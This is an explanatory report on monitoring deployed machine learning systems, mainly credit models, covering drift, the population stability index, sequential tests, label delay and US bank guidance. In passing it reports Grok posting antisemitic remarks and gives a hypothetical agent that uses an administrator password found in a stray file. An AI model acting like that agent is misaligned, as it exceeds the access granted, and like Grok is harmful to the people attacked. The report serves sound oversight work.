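# Continuous monitoring of deployed machine learning systems: methods, guidance and enforcement

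## What monitoring a deployed model means

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past examples and applies to new cases. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, hospitals to identify patients who may be deteriorating, employers to sort job applications, and technology companies to run chatbots. Developers test a model before release on data much like the examples it learned from. Monitoring, which begins after release, is the repeated measurement of a system in real use, with a rule for when someone must act. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses the word more broadly, for any type of measurement after deployment. The narrower sense is more useful because measurement protects people only if someone has to act on the results.

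Suppose a bank uses a model to assess applicants for consumer loans. The model's input is each applicant's income, existing debts and years in the current job. Its prediction is the probability that the applicant will default, and the label is the true outcome, whether the borrower repaid. The bank trained the model on loans from years of low interest rates, and rates then rise. New applicants look the same on paper as the old ones, but more of them fall behind on payments. Borrowers with a predicted default risk of 5% now default at a rate of 10%, so the bank is pricing their loans at half the real risk. The software raises no error, because the forms are still complete and the predictions are still numbers between 0 and 1. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, call such failures silent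 because the system stays available and its answers remain technically valid while their quality declines.

The bank would find the error by comparing predictions with the true outcomes, or labels, but each label arrives some time after the prediction, an interval called the label delay. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts this delay at 12 to 36 months in consumer credit and 30 to 180 days in fraud detection. Some labels never arrive. An applicant whom the bank turns down can neither repay nor default, so the bank never learns which refusals were mistakes and can check only the loans its model approved.

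### How the data can change

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or in how inputs relate to outcomes. Write X for the input and Y for the label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of input and outcome, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how often each kind of applicant turns up. P(Y|X), which the loan model tries to estimate, describes how likely each outcome is for a given kind of applicant. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same inputs come to have different outcomes. Label shift is a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of each outcome. Some researchers call label shift "prior probability shift" and concept drift "concept shift".

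An invented example shows how these differ. Three quarters of a bank's applicants have secure jobs, and 4% of them default. The other quarter have insecure jobs, and 20% of them default, so the overall default rate is 8%. Three changes could each raise it to 12%.

| | Share of applicants with insecure jobs | Default rate, secure jobs | Default rate, insecure jobs | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
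| Training period | 25% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| Concept drift | 25% | 8% | 24% | 12% |
| Label shift (strict sense) | 27% | 6% | 28% | 12% |

After the covariate shift, a model that learned the rates of 4% and 20% still predicts the right rate for every applicant, but the bank has more risky applicants. (A real model can do worse, because its estimates may be poor for kinds of applicant that were rare in training.) After the concept drift, every prediction is four percentage points too low.

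The last row uses the stricter definition from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), in which P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays fixed. The paper's motivating example is medical diagnosis, where an outbreak can make a disease more common without changing its symptoms. In the loan example, the share of defaulters rises but their characteristics stay the same. The default rate for each kind of applicant then changes too, by an amount that Bayes' theorem determines. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the correction, which requires only the new overall default rate. Concept drift has no such formula because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed in an unknown way.

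A bank that is still waiting for repayments can fill in only the first column of numbers, where the row for concept drift is identical to the row for the training period. Solozobov tested this on 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club by changing the relation between inputs and outcomes while leaving the inputs alone. None of four measures that work without labels moved. The design guaranteed that result, since the measures contain no information about outcomes, but the limit also applies in practice, and fraudsters have a motive to exploit it. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that they can change their methods while keeping their transactions statistically ordinary. Input drift, which is visible without labels, is among the properties most often monitored in the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, while concept drift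 is monitored in only two.

The categories can also be hard to tell apart. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, since the incomes on application forms go up. But if prices rise too, a given income covers less of a borrower's costs, so the same input now carries a higher risk, which is concept drift. A team that has found drift still has to work out which kind it is.

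### Three kinds of failure

Drift matters because it affects predictions, most familiarly by making them less accurate. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of the banks reported that Covid had harmed the performance of their machine learning models, according to the Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). The answers do not show how large the losses were. A loss of accuracy need not be unfair or dangerous. For example, if default risk rises by the same amount among all groups of customers, the predictions get equally worse for everyone.

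Unequal treatment can arise while overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose a bank's model correctly assesses 90% of 9,000 applicants from a majority group and 90% of 1,000 from a minority. An update then raises accuracy to 91% for the majority and lowers it to 81% for the minority. Overall accuracy is still exactly 90%, so a bank that tracks only that number will miss the change, even though the minority now suffers almost twice as many errors as before. Naveed and colleagues describe the same pattern in recommendation systems, where outcomes for a protected group can deteriorate while accuracy remains stable. Fairness measures differ in which outcomes or errors they compare between groups, but all of them require the bank to split its results by group.

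A deployed system can also become unsafe without losing accuracy. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The company blamed a faulty system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that an update on 7 July had brought obsolete instructions back into use and stayed live for 16 hours. If that is right, an accuracy test of the language model would have given the same score before and after the update. An event like this, in which a deployed system causes harm or comes close to it, is called an incident.

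Grok's posts attacked a group of people, so that case overlaps with unequal treatment. A clearer example of unsafe behavior involves an agent, a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps with software tools. A bank asks its agent to correct a customer's address. The agent makes the right correction, and would do so for any customer, but it acts unsafely by getting into the database with an administrator's password that it found in a stray file.

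### The monitoring loop

Monitoring starts with the choice of a measure, and a poor choice can hide a failure completely. A loan model has to rank applicants correctly by risk and give each one the right probability. Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. In the example of concept drift in the table above, applicants with insecure jobs are still the riskier ones, so the ranking is still correct, but every probability is wrong. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) includes a separate check on calibration because a lender with a sound ranking can still misprice its loans. Its numeric thresholds and decision rules were fixed before any results were interpreted, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

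Next come the reference data, usually from training or validation, with which the team will compare live data, and a threshold, the value of the measure at which an alarm goes off. The team then collects live data and makes the comparison. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) sets out the comparison as two rules. Where labels exist, the alarm goes off if

performance now < performance on validation data − δ

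where δ is the loss of performance that the team will tolerate. Where labels do not exist, it goes off if the distribution of the model's outputs has moved further than some limit ε from its distribution in an earlier period. The second rule detects a change in the model's output, which may or may not be a change for the worse.

Neither rule specifies how to choose δ or ε, and chance makes the choice difficult. Suppose the bank expects 8% of the loans that mature each month to have defaulted, and sets its threshold at 10%. With 500 loans a month, chance alone will push the rate past 10% about one month in twenty, causing a false alarm, which is an alarm when nothing that matters has changed. With 5,000 loans a month, this would practically never happen. For this reason, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for treating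 every comparison as a formal hypothesis test, which takes the number of cases into account. A test still cannot determine whether a real difference is large enough to matter, so people who know the consequences of an error have to judge that.

An alert should reach a named person, who then investigates. Software now does much of the detecting and alerting, but investigation still depends largely on people reading logs and comparing subgroups. Practitioners also struggle with this step. The most common problem Naveed and colleagues found, in 31 of their sources, was the difficulty of locating a fault among interacting components.

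The right response depends on the cause. If a data feed has broken, the team repairs the data first, because retraining on corrupted records would build the fault into the next model. If an update caused the problem, the team can roll back to the previous version. Concept drift usually calls for retraining once enough new labels exist. Until then, the bank can withdraw the model or restrict its use, for instance by sending all large loans to a human underwriter.

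Drift alone is a weak reason to retrain. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, replayed the history of 1.35 million loans, choosing each year whether to do nothing, recalibrate the model (correct its probabilities but keep its ranking), retrain it, or do both. They set the cost of retraining at five times that of recalibration. A policy that did nothing in years of low drift, and otherwise chose an action based on the drift and the measured performance, cost about 73% less than retraining every year. Its performance also varied less from year to year, though its ranking was slightly worse. The 73% figure probably overstates the saving, because Rahman and Tabassum picked a threshold after comparing results over all nine years, which no lender could do in advance, and recalibrated on the previous year's outcomes,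 many of which a real lender would not yet know.

### Where to measure, and how often

Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into five layers, of which the model is only one. The data pipeline collects and transforms the inputs, and a team can check it for missing values, wrong formats and stale records. In the model layer, the team can track predictions, calibration and differences between groups. The agent layer is the sequence of plans and tool calls that leads to a final answer. The infrastructure layer is the servers and networks underneath, where the team can track outages and response times. The application layer is where people or other programs use the output, and where complaints, refusals and losses appear.

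How soon a fault is found depends on which layer is monitored. Suppose the bank's supplier of income data switches from annual to monthly figures. The servers run normally, and the model applies its rule correctly to incomes that are a twelfth of their true value. A simple range check in the pipeline would catch this the same day. A count of refusals in the application would reveal it within a week or so. Comparing predictions with repayments would take a year or more and might still miss the fault, because most of the people affected never got a loan. None of the 94 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. Not every system has all five, though; a conventional loan model, for example, has no agent steps to monitor.

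Guidance often calls for monitoring to be "continuous", but the word has no settled meaning. At one of the workshops behind the NIST publication, a participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A filter on a chatbot may check every request and reply, while many conventional models are checked nightly or monthly on accumulated data. Under Rahman and Tabassum's loan policies, the evidence was checked once a year. The sensible interval depends on how fast harm can spread and how fast evidence arrives. Sixteen hours was a long time for Grok. A bank gains little from recalculating its default statistics every minute if the newest labels describe decisions from two years ago.

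### Scope, detail and enforceability

These decisions often involve more than one organisation. The provider develops and supplies a system, and the deployer uses it. When a bank buys its loan model from a software company, the bank holds the repayment records and the company knows how the model works, so neither can easily investigate a failure alone. Laws, regulators' guidance, technical standards and company handbooks are all meant to settle who should do what, and three questions show how they differ.

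A document's scope is the range of systems, organisations and kinds of failure it covers. A rule about bias in hiring software, for example, may not help an applicant rejected by a model that is inaccurate but unbiased. Detail is how precisely the document specifies measures, thresholds, frequency, responsibility and response. "Monitor performance regularly" leaves all of these open, whereas an instruction to compare predicted with observed defaults each month, and to suspend the model if the gap exceeds two percentage points, leaves little open. Enforceability depends on who can check compliance and what happens when an organisation doesn't comply. A document can be strong in one respect and weak in another. A voluntary handbook may specify an exact threshold but bind nobody, while a statute with heavy fines may require only "appropriate" monitoring, which a bank could argue means checking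 once a year.

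## Detecting drift in a loan model before repayments are known

While a bank waits for repayments, its monitoring team has only the application data and the model's predictions. It can compare both with reference data and treat a large difference as a warning. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes using drift as a proxy for performance when labels are missing. This can cause false alarms when inputs drift but predictions stay good, and it can miss predictions getting worse if the inputs haven't changed.

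### The population stability index

Banks mostly rely on the population stability index (PSI). Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, call it the most widely used measure of population change in credit risk. The team divides the reference cases into bins, by predicted risk or by one input such as income, and records the share e of cases in each bin. It then records the share a of live cases in the same bins and adds up over all bins:

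PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Both factors are positive for a bin that has grown and negative for one that has shrunk, so their product is positive and every change adds to the total. Suppose the bank sets five risk bins that each hold 20% of the applicants in the training data, and this month's applicants are riskier.

| Bin | Reference share e | Live share a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
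| 1 (lowest risk) | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 5 (highest risk) | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.135 |

The index doesn't show whether applicants have become riskier or safer. If the live shares were reversed, with 30% of applicants in the safest bin, the total would still be 0.135, even though that shift would be good for the bank.

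By convention, a PSI below 0.1 calls for no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 for an investigation, and one above 0.25 for possibly rebuilding the model. Potgieter and colleagues trace the name and the cut-offs to a 1994 book by E. M. Lewis, who gave the cut-offs in an example without tying them to a sample size or a defined amount of shift. Later writers repeated them. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), for instance, takes them from a 2006 textbook by Siddiqi. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that banks apply the cut-offs without considering how often they lead to false alarms or missed shifts.

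Those rates depend heavily on the number of cases. If the population has not changed, n × PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of live cases and B the number of bins. The average of that distribution is B − 1, so chance alone produces an average PSI of about (B − 1)/n. With ten bins and 50 cases, that is 0.18, which falls in the "investigate" band. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million such samples with no shift and found that the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of them. With 100 cases, the figure dropped to 0.9%. Samples this small do occur in banking, and Potgieter and colleagues cite reports from three South African banks for portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers.

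Potgieter and colleagues also argue that the cut-offs miss real shifts in large samples. When they simulated a shift with a true PSI of 0.1, ten bins and 500 cases, the index almost never reached 0.25. This is weaker evidence against the cut-offs than the first result, since a true value of 0.1 ought to stay below 0.25. It shows only that the upper cut-off marks a large shift, and nobody has established that shifts of that size are the ones that hurt a lender. When the PSI is close to a cut-off, chance can also determine which side a sample falls on. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), one input had an average PSI above 0.25, yet 27.5% of the simulated samples fell below that cut-off.

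Unlike these fixed cut-offs, a statistical test takes the number of applicants into account. In the example above, a PSI of 0.135 is weak evidence of drift with 50 applicants, because n × PSI is 6.8 and chance would produce a value at least that high about 15% of the time. With 500 applicants, the same PSI is very strong evidence, because n × PSI is 68, which chance would practically never produce. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) provides a standard error for PSI for such tests, and Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derive chi-square benchmarks for two related measures.

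In a very large portfolio, tests have the opposite problem of flagging trivial shifts. With a million borrowers and five bins, any PSI above 0.00001 is statistically significant. Potgieter and colleagues propose that the bank first decide how far the share of any one category may move, say five percentage points, and raise an alarm only on evidence of a larger move. This tolerance also limits how much the portfolio's default rate can change. Suppose the default rates in five categories are 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, which add up to 30%. If no share moves by more than five points, the overall default rate cannot change by more than 0.05 × 30%, or 1.5 points. This limit holds only if the default rate within each category stays the same, meaning there is no concept drift.

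Anyone calculating the index also has to decide how to treat empty bins. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that the index becomes infinite when a category appears in one population but not the other. Potgieter and colleagues' version of the formula leaves out any bin with no live cases, so a group of applicants that has disappeared completely adds nothing to the sum.

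### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

For a continuous input such as income, a team can avoid bins altogether with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For every income level, it calculates the share of applicants at or below that level, once in the reference data and once in the live data. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the table above, the two safest bins together hold 40% of the reference cases and 25% of the live ones, a gap of 15 points, and no other point on the scale has a larger one. The team then checks whether chance could plausibly produce such a gap in samples of that size. (The standard critical values assume continuous data, so they do not suit a score with only five levels.)

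Neither measure closely tracks whether the predictions are still accurate. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) compared several monitors on eight public data sets. PSI and the KS test detected shifts easily but failed to identify when performance fell, and they produced too many false positives. Solozobov cites a similar experience with deployed supply-chain models, where every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered to the business.

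### False alarms and sequential tests

Suppose the bank tests 50 independent inputs every day at the 5% level. Each test raises an alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, so the bank can expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day, with at least one on 92% of days. That is more than 900 a year, and a team that receives this many will soon stop investigating them. If the inputs are correlated, as income and debt usually are, the average is still 2.5 a day, but the alarms come in clusters.

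The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 50 inputs is then tested at the 0.1% level, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day falls to about 5%. False alarms would still occur on about 18 days a year, because the correction accounts for the number of inputs but not for repeating the tests every day. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a paper from American Express, uses KS tests with this correction as a baseline for its own method.

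Repeated testing is just as harmful when the team keeps adding new cases to one growing sample. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a process that never changed and applied a standard test at the 10% level. The false-alarm rate stayed near 10% when they tested once, but when they retested as data came in, the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon climbed well above that. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) likewise found that a monitoring scheme without a correction for repeated testing far exceeded its nominal 5% false-alarm rate.

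Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore designed a sequential test, which limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the model. It also ignores drift that does no harm, because it tracks the model's errors directly. The bank first chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each prediction, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. From labelled reference data it calculates U, an upper confidence bound on the average loss before release. As labels for live cases arrive, it calculates L(t), a lower confidence bound on the average loss so far. The alarm goes off when

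L(t) > U + ε

where ε is the increase in loss that the bank will tolerate. An ordinary confidence bound is reliable only at a sample size fixed in advance. L(t) comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are wide enough to be correct at every moment simultaneously, with a chosen probability. The bank can look as often as it likes, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit δ, such as 5%.

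The test is conservative, so it is slow to raise an alarm. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 reference cases gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points between the measured error rate and its upper bound. With that margin, if a model's measured error rate is 10% and the bank tolerates an increase of five points, L(t) has to exceed 17.5% to trigger an alarm. Where the data drift over time, the test also averages over all live cases since release. After two years at an error rate of 10%, a sudden rise to 20% takes two more years to lift that average to 15%. To reduce this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and responding to the first alarm, but this weakens the guarantee. With δ at 5% and a new test each month, the bank can be sure only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months.

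The experiments support the decision to track errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and fed them to a network trained on clean images. Only moving the digit within the frame, arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye, consistently reduced the network's accuracy. A monitor that measured visible change would have ranked the distortions quite differently.

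The test needs true labels, though they may arrive late. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) removes that requirement by replacing the true errors with estimates from a second model trained to predict the first model's errors. The bank then has to trust that the second model has not drifted as well.

### Drift that no label-free monitor can detect

Solozobov's study of Lending Club, introduced above, shows how well a bank can detect drift using only inputs and predictions. Solozobov trained a logistic regression, a simple standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, on loans from 2008 and applied it unchanged to the loans of each year from 2009 to 2018. The study compared each year with 2008 on four measures: the PSI of the model's scores, the PSI of six inputs such as income and credit score, the entropy of the predictions (how uncertain they are), and the KS gap in the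 model's confidence.

Solozobov then ran four scenarios. One left the data unchanged. Another added random noise to three inputs, rising from 0.3 times each input's standard deviation in 2009 to 2 times by 2013. A mixed scenario added exactly the same noise and also switched some loan outcomes between repaid and defaulted, 2% of them at first and 20% from 2013. The pure concept drift scenario left the inputs unchanged and switched 3% of outcomes at first and 25% from 2013. The results for 2013 are typical.

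| Scenario | Score PSI | Input PSI | Entropy | KS gap in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added change | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise in the inputs | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Same noise, 20% of outcomes flipped | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Inputs unchanged, 25% of outcomes flipped | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

In all ten years, the last scenario matched the first on every measure, and the two scenarios with noise matched each other. The default rate in 2013 was 16%. If the flips fell evenly on good and bad loans, they raised it to about 33%, so defaults doubled and no measure moved. Solozobov's companion study of 590,540 online payments found the same pattern for fraud. These results confirm that the software worked. As the first section noted, the design guaranteed them, and the argument takes two lines:

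1. A label-free monitor calculates some statistic T from the inputs and the predictions, and the predictions depend only on the inputs, so T is a function of X alone.
2. If P(X) stays the same, the distribution of T stays the same, whatever happens to P(Y|X).

Combining several monitors does not help, because the combination is also a function of X. Tan and colleagues likewise state that without labels, a team can detect only drift that changes the inputs. Even then, the monitor responds only to the change in inputs, as the identical middle rows of the table show. Disagreement between fixed models is also a function of X, so by the same argument it cannot reveal concept drift when the inputs look normal, although Solozobov suggests it might. It could do so only if someone had trained one of the models on newer labels. New information can help. For example, a bank that also monitors local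 unemployment or consumer prices may notice a change that the application forms do not reflect.

Monitors can also miss drift they would normally detect if their alarms are already on. Lending Club's customers changed so much after 2008 that the PSI of the inputs was above 0.5 in every later year, twice the customary upper cut-off, even before Solozobov altered the data. From 2012 all four alarms were on permanently, so adding noise could not trigger a new one, and in 2013 it moved two of the four measures slightly closer to normal. The noise did change the raw values, raising the PSI of the inputs by as much as 1.84 above its value in the unaltered data. But a real bank has no unaltered copy to compare with, as Solozobov acknowledges. The payments data changed much less, with a PSI below 0.07 throughout. A bank could keep its alarms useful by replacing the model and the reference data more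 often than once in eleven years.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A well-calibrated model's probabilities indicate how often it is right. Confidence-based performance estimation uses them to estimate accuracy without labels. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas used in NannyML, an open-source monitoring library. Suppose a bank predicts that an applicant will default whenever the model's probability of default is at least 50%, and four people apply.

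| Applicant | Predicted probability of default | Prediction | Probability that the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Default | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | Default | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | Repay | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | Repay | 0.9 |

The last column sums to 3.1, so the expected accuracy is 3.1/4, or 77.5%. The same probabilities give the expected number of each kind of error. The bank would refuse A and B, of whom an expected 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 would have repaid, and lend to C and D, of whom an expected 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 will default. Over thousands of applicants, such estimates become quite precise.

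The method works well under covariate shift, as the example of the invented bank in the first section shows. The bank's model predicts that everyone will repay, so its estimated accuracy in the training period is 0.75 × 96% for secure jobs plus 0.25 × 80% for insecure ones, or 92%. When the share of applicants with insecure jobs rises to half, the estimate falls to 88%, which matches the true accuracy exactly. The method estimates the loss of accuracy, whereas a PSI would have shown only that the applicants had changed.

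Concept drift makes this estimate inaccurate. If the default rates rise to 8% and 24% and the mix of applicants stays the same, true accuracy is again 88%, but the estimate remains at 92% because the model still outputs the old probabilities. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) states that the average score is an unbiased estimate of the rate of correct answers as long as the scores are calibrated on current data, which is an assumption between recalibrations. In the fraud study, Solozobov writes that concept drift typically leads the method to overestimate performance, but if default rates fell in the example, the estimate would be too low.

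Covariate shift can also make the estimate wrong if the model is calibrated only on average. A model that overstates the risk of workers with secure jobs and understates the risk of those with insecure jobs may look perfectly calibrated in the training period, but its estimate will go wrong as soon as the mix of borrowers changes. A lender should therefore check calibration separately for each large group of borrowers, though it can do so only for people who received a loan.

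### Disagreement between models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring). Many slightly different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar cases but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Where they disagree, the training data did not determine the answer, and the deployed model is more likely to be wrong. D3M works in three stages and raises an alarm when the disagreement is unusually high.

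The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over possible outputs for each case. The deployed model's prediction is the average of that distribution. The developers use random draws from the distribution in place of predictions from alternative models, so they don't have to train those models.

In calibration, the developers measure how much disagreement is normal. They take a batch of held-out cases from the same population as the training data, for example 50 patients, and draw many alternative sets of predictions for it. They calculate how often each set differs from the deployed model's predictions and keep only the highest rate. They repeat this with many batches to get a distribution of highest rates. They don't need labels at this stage.

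After deployment, the team collects a batch of live cases of the same size and calculates its highest rate of disagreement in the same way. If that rate is in the top 10% of the calibration results, the alarm goes off. For example, if 90% of the calibration batches had a highest rate below 14%, a live batch with a highest rate of 22% would trigger the alarm. Even if the population has not changed, about 10% of batches will trigger it, but the team can choose a stricter limit. Monitoring after deployment doesn't require the training data, which is useful when they contain medical or financial records.

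Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public data sets in which models are known to perform worse after a shift. The strongest competing method was Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and adjusts a model again for each check. Each table cell gives the share of harmful shifts that D3M detected, followed by the share that Detectron detected.

| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
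|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% / 24% | 25% / 57% | 69% / 82% |
| Photographs from a newly collected test set | 40% / 37% | 45% / 54% | 74% / 83% |
| Tissue images from different hospitals | 89% / 97% | 93% / 100% | 99% / 96% |

Detectron did better in six of the nine comparisons, so the reasons to choose D3M are convenience and privacy more than statistical power. D3M's results were also erratic. For 50 heart patients, its detection rate averaged 69% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, so a hospital could by bad luck install a monitor that misses most shifts. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this variability and say that the method needs careful tuning.

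A further test used hospital records and a model that predicts death within 14 days. The model, trained on data from before 2018, lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. Nguyen and colleagues then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to groups with a growing share of older patients. Its performance clearly fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change. The first result is more valuable, because PSI and the KS test tend to raise false alarms when a model's accuracy holds steady.

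The two-line argument also applies to D3M, whose theoretical analysis rules out concept drift by assuming that the correct answer for any given input is the same before and after deployment. If rising interest rates make familiar kinds of borrower default more often, the alternative models will all continue to agree with one another, and all will be wrong. D3M also requires a neural network or something similar, so a bank whose model consists of decision trees could not simply add it.

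### Sampling labels early, or waiting for them

Detecting concept drift requires at least some true outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test so that unlabelled cases can supplement a few labelled ones. Another model, or the deployed model itself, supplies substitute labels for the unlabelled cases, and the labelled cases show how wrong the substitutes are. Suppose the substitutes give an error rate of 6% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, they give 7%, but the true rate is 13%. The substitutes' estimate is six percentage points too low on the labelled cases, so the corrected estimate is 6% plus six points, or 12%. Poor substitutes make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, and the limit on false alarms still holds.

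Zhang and colleagues tried this with one labelled case for every 15 unlabelled ones. In an image task, the model's error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The mixed method raised the alarm at about step 760 and the method using only labels at about step 800, while the label-free method never raised it. When they monitored a language model that answered questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. The mixed method raised the alarm at about step 500 and the method using only labels at about step 530. The mixed method shortened the delay by 12% to 20%, which is a useful but modest gain. The settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would lengthen the delay for both methods.

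A person can label an image in seconds, but no expert can tell whether a loan made last month will be repaid, so a bank has to use partial outcomes such as missed payments. These can mislead because most defaults are known before most repayments. Suppose 80 of 1,000 two-year loans will eventually default, 30 of them in the first six months. After six months, nearly all the loans with a final label are defaults, so a default rate based only on those loans is far too high. Dividing the 30 defaults by all 1,000 loans gives 3%, far below the eventual 8%. The bank can avoid both distortions by comparing loans at the same age. If 3% of earlier loans had defaulted after six months and 4% of the latest 5,000 have, that is 200 defaults where the bank expected 150, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

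Monitoring early defaults can reveal concept drift a year or more before the final labels do, as long as the drift affects early defaults. It will miss a change that only makes borrowers default in their second year. It also leaves out everyone the bank refused. To learn about them, the bank would have to lend to a small random sample of the applicants the model rejects, and accept the resulting losses.

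Waiting for the final labels is simpler, but the damage from drift continues in the meantime. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured how label delay affects drift detection in a model for mental-health data. The model's precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no label-free monitor reliably signalled the decline. A detector with immediate access to labels raised the alarm soon after the decline began, and a one-week label delay postponed the alarm by about a week. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental health, the detector had still not raised the alarm when the simulation ended. A bank that makes 5,000 loans a month and waits 12 to 36 months for each outcome will have made 60,000 to 180,000 loans under the new conditions before it learns how the first of them turned out.

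## US bank guidance on monitoring models

US bank regulators were already issuing guidance on models in the 1990s. In 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, broadened it to cover every aspect of managing the risks that models create in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers call this guidance SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which is much shorter and less demanding.

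### Monitoring under SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve and OCC used "validation" to mean all checking that a model performs as expected, before and after release. After release, validation consisted of ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Ongoing monitoring included process verification, benchmarking and the analysis of overrides. Outcomes analysis compared the model's outputs with what happened.

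Process verification checks that each component works as designed. Staff confirm that the input data are still accurate and complete, that only approved people can change the code, and that a log records every change. These checks should catch a fault like the switch to monthly incomes in the first section's example.

Benchmarking compares the model with an alternative, such as another firm's model or data from a credit bureau. Banks should investigate discrepancies, though the error may be in the benchmark. The agencies also warned banks not to rely too heavily on a close match, since two models can share an error.

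An override is a decision by staff to ignore, alter or reverse the model's output. Suppose underwriters lend to 200 applicants whom the model would refuse, and these applicants repay as reliably as other borrowers. Under SR 11-7, a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, often meant the model needed revision. Overrides like these also give the bank repayment labels it would otherwise never get. But the underwriters chose applicants they trusted, so the 200 are not a random sample of those the model would refuse.

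Outcomes analysis depends on the model's purpose. Some tests check the ranking of borrowers and others calibration, so the agencies advised banks to use several. One form is back-testing, which compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use, over the same length of time as the forecast. A model that predicts default within two years therefore needs loans that are two years old. Suppose it predicted that 8% of 5,000 such loans, or 400, would default. If borrowers default independently of one another, the number will fall between about 362 and 438 in 95% of cases, so 470 defaults would require an explanation. (In a recession many borrowers default together, which makes the realistic range wider.)

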